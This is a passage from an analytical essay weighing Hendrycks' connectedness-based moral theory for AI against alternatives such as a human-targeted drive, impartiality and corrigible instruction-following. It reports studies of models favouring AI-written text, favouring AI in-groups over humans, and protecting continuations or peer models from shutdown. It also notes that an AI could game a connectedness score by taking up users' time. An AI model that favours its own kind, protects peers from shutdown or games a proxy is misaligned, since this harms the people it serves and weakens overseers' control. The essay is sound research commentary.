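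He gives other reasons why AIs would spare strangers. Everyone gains from norms against cruelty, so an AI has an interest in upholding them. An AI that discards weak partners will look unreliable to other AIs. If many AIs each have close ties to different people, an attack on humanity would threaten all of those AIs, giving them reason to resist it together.

That last argument gives an AI more reason to protect humanity than to protect the woman on the scooter. If she has no AI of her own, because she can't afford one or doesn't want one, no AI loses part of itself when she is stranded. She then has to rely on the norms, which an AI has reason to follow only while it would lose something by breaking them.

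### Two quantities that no sensor measures

Connectedness depends on a world state, n(X), which is the number of individuals anywhere that hold item X. Suppose the operator copies the AI's conversation log into a second model. The private memory now has three holders, and the user's connectedness drops from 0.125 to about 0.083. If nobody tells the AI, its record stays the same, so a sensor-level rule would not reflect the drop.

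Wellbeing is no easier to measure. Hendrycks leaves open whether it means pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else, and whether connectedness should count all information or only information in the mind. An AI would have to estimate both wellbeing and connectedness with predictors, so it would again be using internal signals as proxies.

His own estimates for people rely partly on hours of shared attention and conversation. An AI that measured connectedness this way could raise its score by taking up more of a happy user's time, whether or not this helped the user.

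### Is similarity the right reason to care?

One objection in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, is that similarity doesn't matter morally. If two people are alike except that one shares your favourite colour, the theory gives you more reason to help that one. Hendrycks says that traits such as race provide "negligible reasons" for concern because so many people share them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that they should provide none, and giving common traits less weight can make a reason tiny but can't remove it.

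According to the critique, the theory also recommends saving a stranger's child who happens to resemble you more than your own child does. This objection seems less fair, because most of the weight in Hendrycks's estimates comes from shared history, which the stranger's child would lack. But the critique's next case, a spouse with dementia, is a serious problem for the theory. In the example with four items, a user who forgets the private conversation drops from 0.125 to zero, perhaps just when they most need help.

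Bentham's Bulldog also thinks the theory gives the wrong reason for helping those close to us. We should help a child for the child's sake, not because the child is partly us. If we learned that each person is a separate, indivisible soul, the theory would seem to imply that we should care only about ourselves. Hendrycks allows that connectedness need not depend on identity, and that the equation is a general formula for weighted wellbeing. The formula would then avoid this objection, but he would need another argument for these particular weights.

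The size of the weights is also a problem. One objection in the critique is that you matter 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger, and on the estimates above the figure is about 916 billion. At that ratio, India's 1.4 billion people together count for about 1/650 as much as you. Hendrycks points out that resources do far more good for people in need than for the comfortable. But feeding India would outweigh your lunch only if the average person there gained more than 650 times as much from being fed as you gain from your lunch.

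The objections to the discount are probably the most damaging. If a thousand identical copies of someone are in pain, their suffering counts no more than one person's would. Adding miserable people can also count as an improvement. Suppose everyone alive has a wellbeing of −10, and we create an equal number of similar people at −9. The average on the items they all share rises to −9.5, so the formula gives a better score even though twice as many people are miserable.

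The same effect shows up in ordinary life. Suppose the AI and its user both have a wellbeing of 10, and the user tells a friend whose wellbeing is 2 about a private conversation with the AI. The memory of that conversation contributed (1/4)(10 + 10)/2 = 2.5 to the AI's score before the friend knew about it. Afterward it contributes (1/4)(10 + 10 + 2)/3, or about 1.8, even if nobody feels worse. An AI built on this formula would have a reason to discourage its user from confiding in unhappy people.

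Hendrycks notes that the theory doesn't strictly need the discount. Dropping it would answer the complaint about copies, but other AIs would again rank above the people the theory is supposed to protect, with another model scoring 0.75 and the user 0.25.

In September 2026, Hendrycks restated the theory in *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay in AI Frontiers. He presents the theory as a formal version of commonsense morality, in which parents rightly care more for their own children. He mainly attacks the rival view that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and doesn't address these objections.

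### Do models already favour their own kind?

Early evidence came from models that judged written work. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues linked models' preference for their own summaries to their ability to recognise those summaries. Laurito and colleagues reported in *AI-AI Bias* (2024) that models tend to prefer text by language models to text by people. They warned that AI systems that make economic decisions could end up discriminating against humans.

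The final version of that study, from 2025, used 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. A person and five language models each described every item, and the same five models then chose between the human description and a model's. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

This could be loyalty to AIs or just a taste for a certain style. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test whether each model also preferred its own writing to that of other models. On products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, after adjusting for how appealing each writer's text was and how much each judge liked model text in general, the preference for their own was 1.9 percentage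 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

So these models, which are now old, seem to have favored a way of writing more than they favored their own text as such. That would still disadvantage someone who writes their own job application, but the style is a cue that anyone can acquire by asking a model to write for them.

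Labels can also divide agents into camps. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, put 64 agents built on language models into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between members. The agents gave more to their own group. The favouritism disappeared when the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, but it could return when the agents weren't sure this was true. Wang and colleagues infer that the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when they believe a human is present. A person who reaches an AI through a text box can't easily prove that they are human.

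A third experiment, in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026), varied how closely two AIs were related. Three models were placed in a simulated economy where each had to pay 10 credits a round to keep running. Each model chose between packages of tasks that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. The researchers described the other model as, for example, a continuation of the model making the choice, a fork of it, or a model with different weights but similar goals.

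GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and credits for other models less. It would often accept its own shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never to give them to a fork. The two were equally similar to it, since their descriptions differed only in the words "continuation" and "fork". GLM 5.3 behaved much like GPT, though it showed some concern for every kind of partner.

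Claude Fable 5.1 treated nearly all the other models as well as it treated itself, whatever their relation to it. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let the environment shut that model down. Fable favoured its own copies only when the researchers told it they would repeat the test many times and score the average.

Perrault and Wilder stress that changing the framing can alter these choices dramatically, so the results may not carry over to other settings. The experiment shows that some models favour close relatives among AIs, but because none of the partners was human, it does not show that they would favour an AI over a person. Hendrycks also cites findings that models act to protect peer models from shutdown.

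### Other ways to decide who counts

A designer could explicitly aim the drive at humans. The woman on the scooter would then count because she is a person, even if she has little in common with A. Detectors for faces and voices already work well, and the result from Wang and colleagues suggests that the word "human" has a useful effect on language models. But the drive would still depend on a detector, which could miss humans or accept impostors, just as the detector for fleet robots could miss robots or accept impostors. The rule would also leave out animals and any AIs that turn out to be able to suffer.

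Another option is a wide circle, in which every being that can feel counts equally. This removes connectedness from the formula, so the program no longer has to determine who holds which information, but it still has to determine who can feel and how they are doing. The moral argument for a wide circle is that no one loses out for being unfamiliar or unusual, as the woman at the charger does under a rule based on similarity.

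In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks argues against the wide circle on the grounds that humanity could lose its future because of it. If AIs could get far more pleasure than people from the same resources, an impartial agent would want the resources to go to AIs. He cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. An impartial agent might also risk human extinction to increase total pleasure.

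In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a commenter replied that a utilitarian can still want humans to survive and stay in control, since AIs may have no wellbeing, or may suffer. The commenter added that a conclusion isn't wrong just because people dislike it; slave owners, for example, would have disliked what impartiality implied for them. This is a good answer to the claim that impartiality must be false, but a weaker one for a designer who has to choose a drive now, because a powerful system that acted on a mistaken estimate of AI wellbeing could do irreversible harm.

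The owner could also give A instructions instead of a social drive. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he rejects the idea that we need AIs we would trust to rule the universe. On this view, A doesn't have to care about the woman or B, as long as it unplugs at half charge when someone is waiting and people keep the power to correct it.

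Hendrycks thinks this approach will fail as AIs become more capable, because a system that only obeys has no reason to stay loyal once its restraints weaken. He also doubts that a system able to pursue aims over long periods can remain indifferent to its own survival. But he concedes that narrow tools may come close to indifference, and a delivery robot is a fairly narrow tool. Its owner would still have to define "waiting" and "give way" in terms of A's sensors, but could drop "like you" from the rule.
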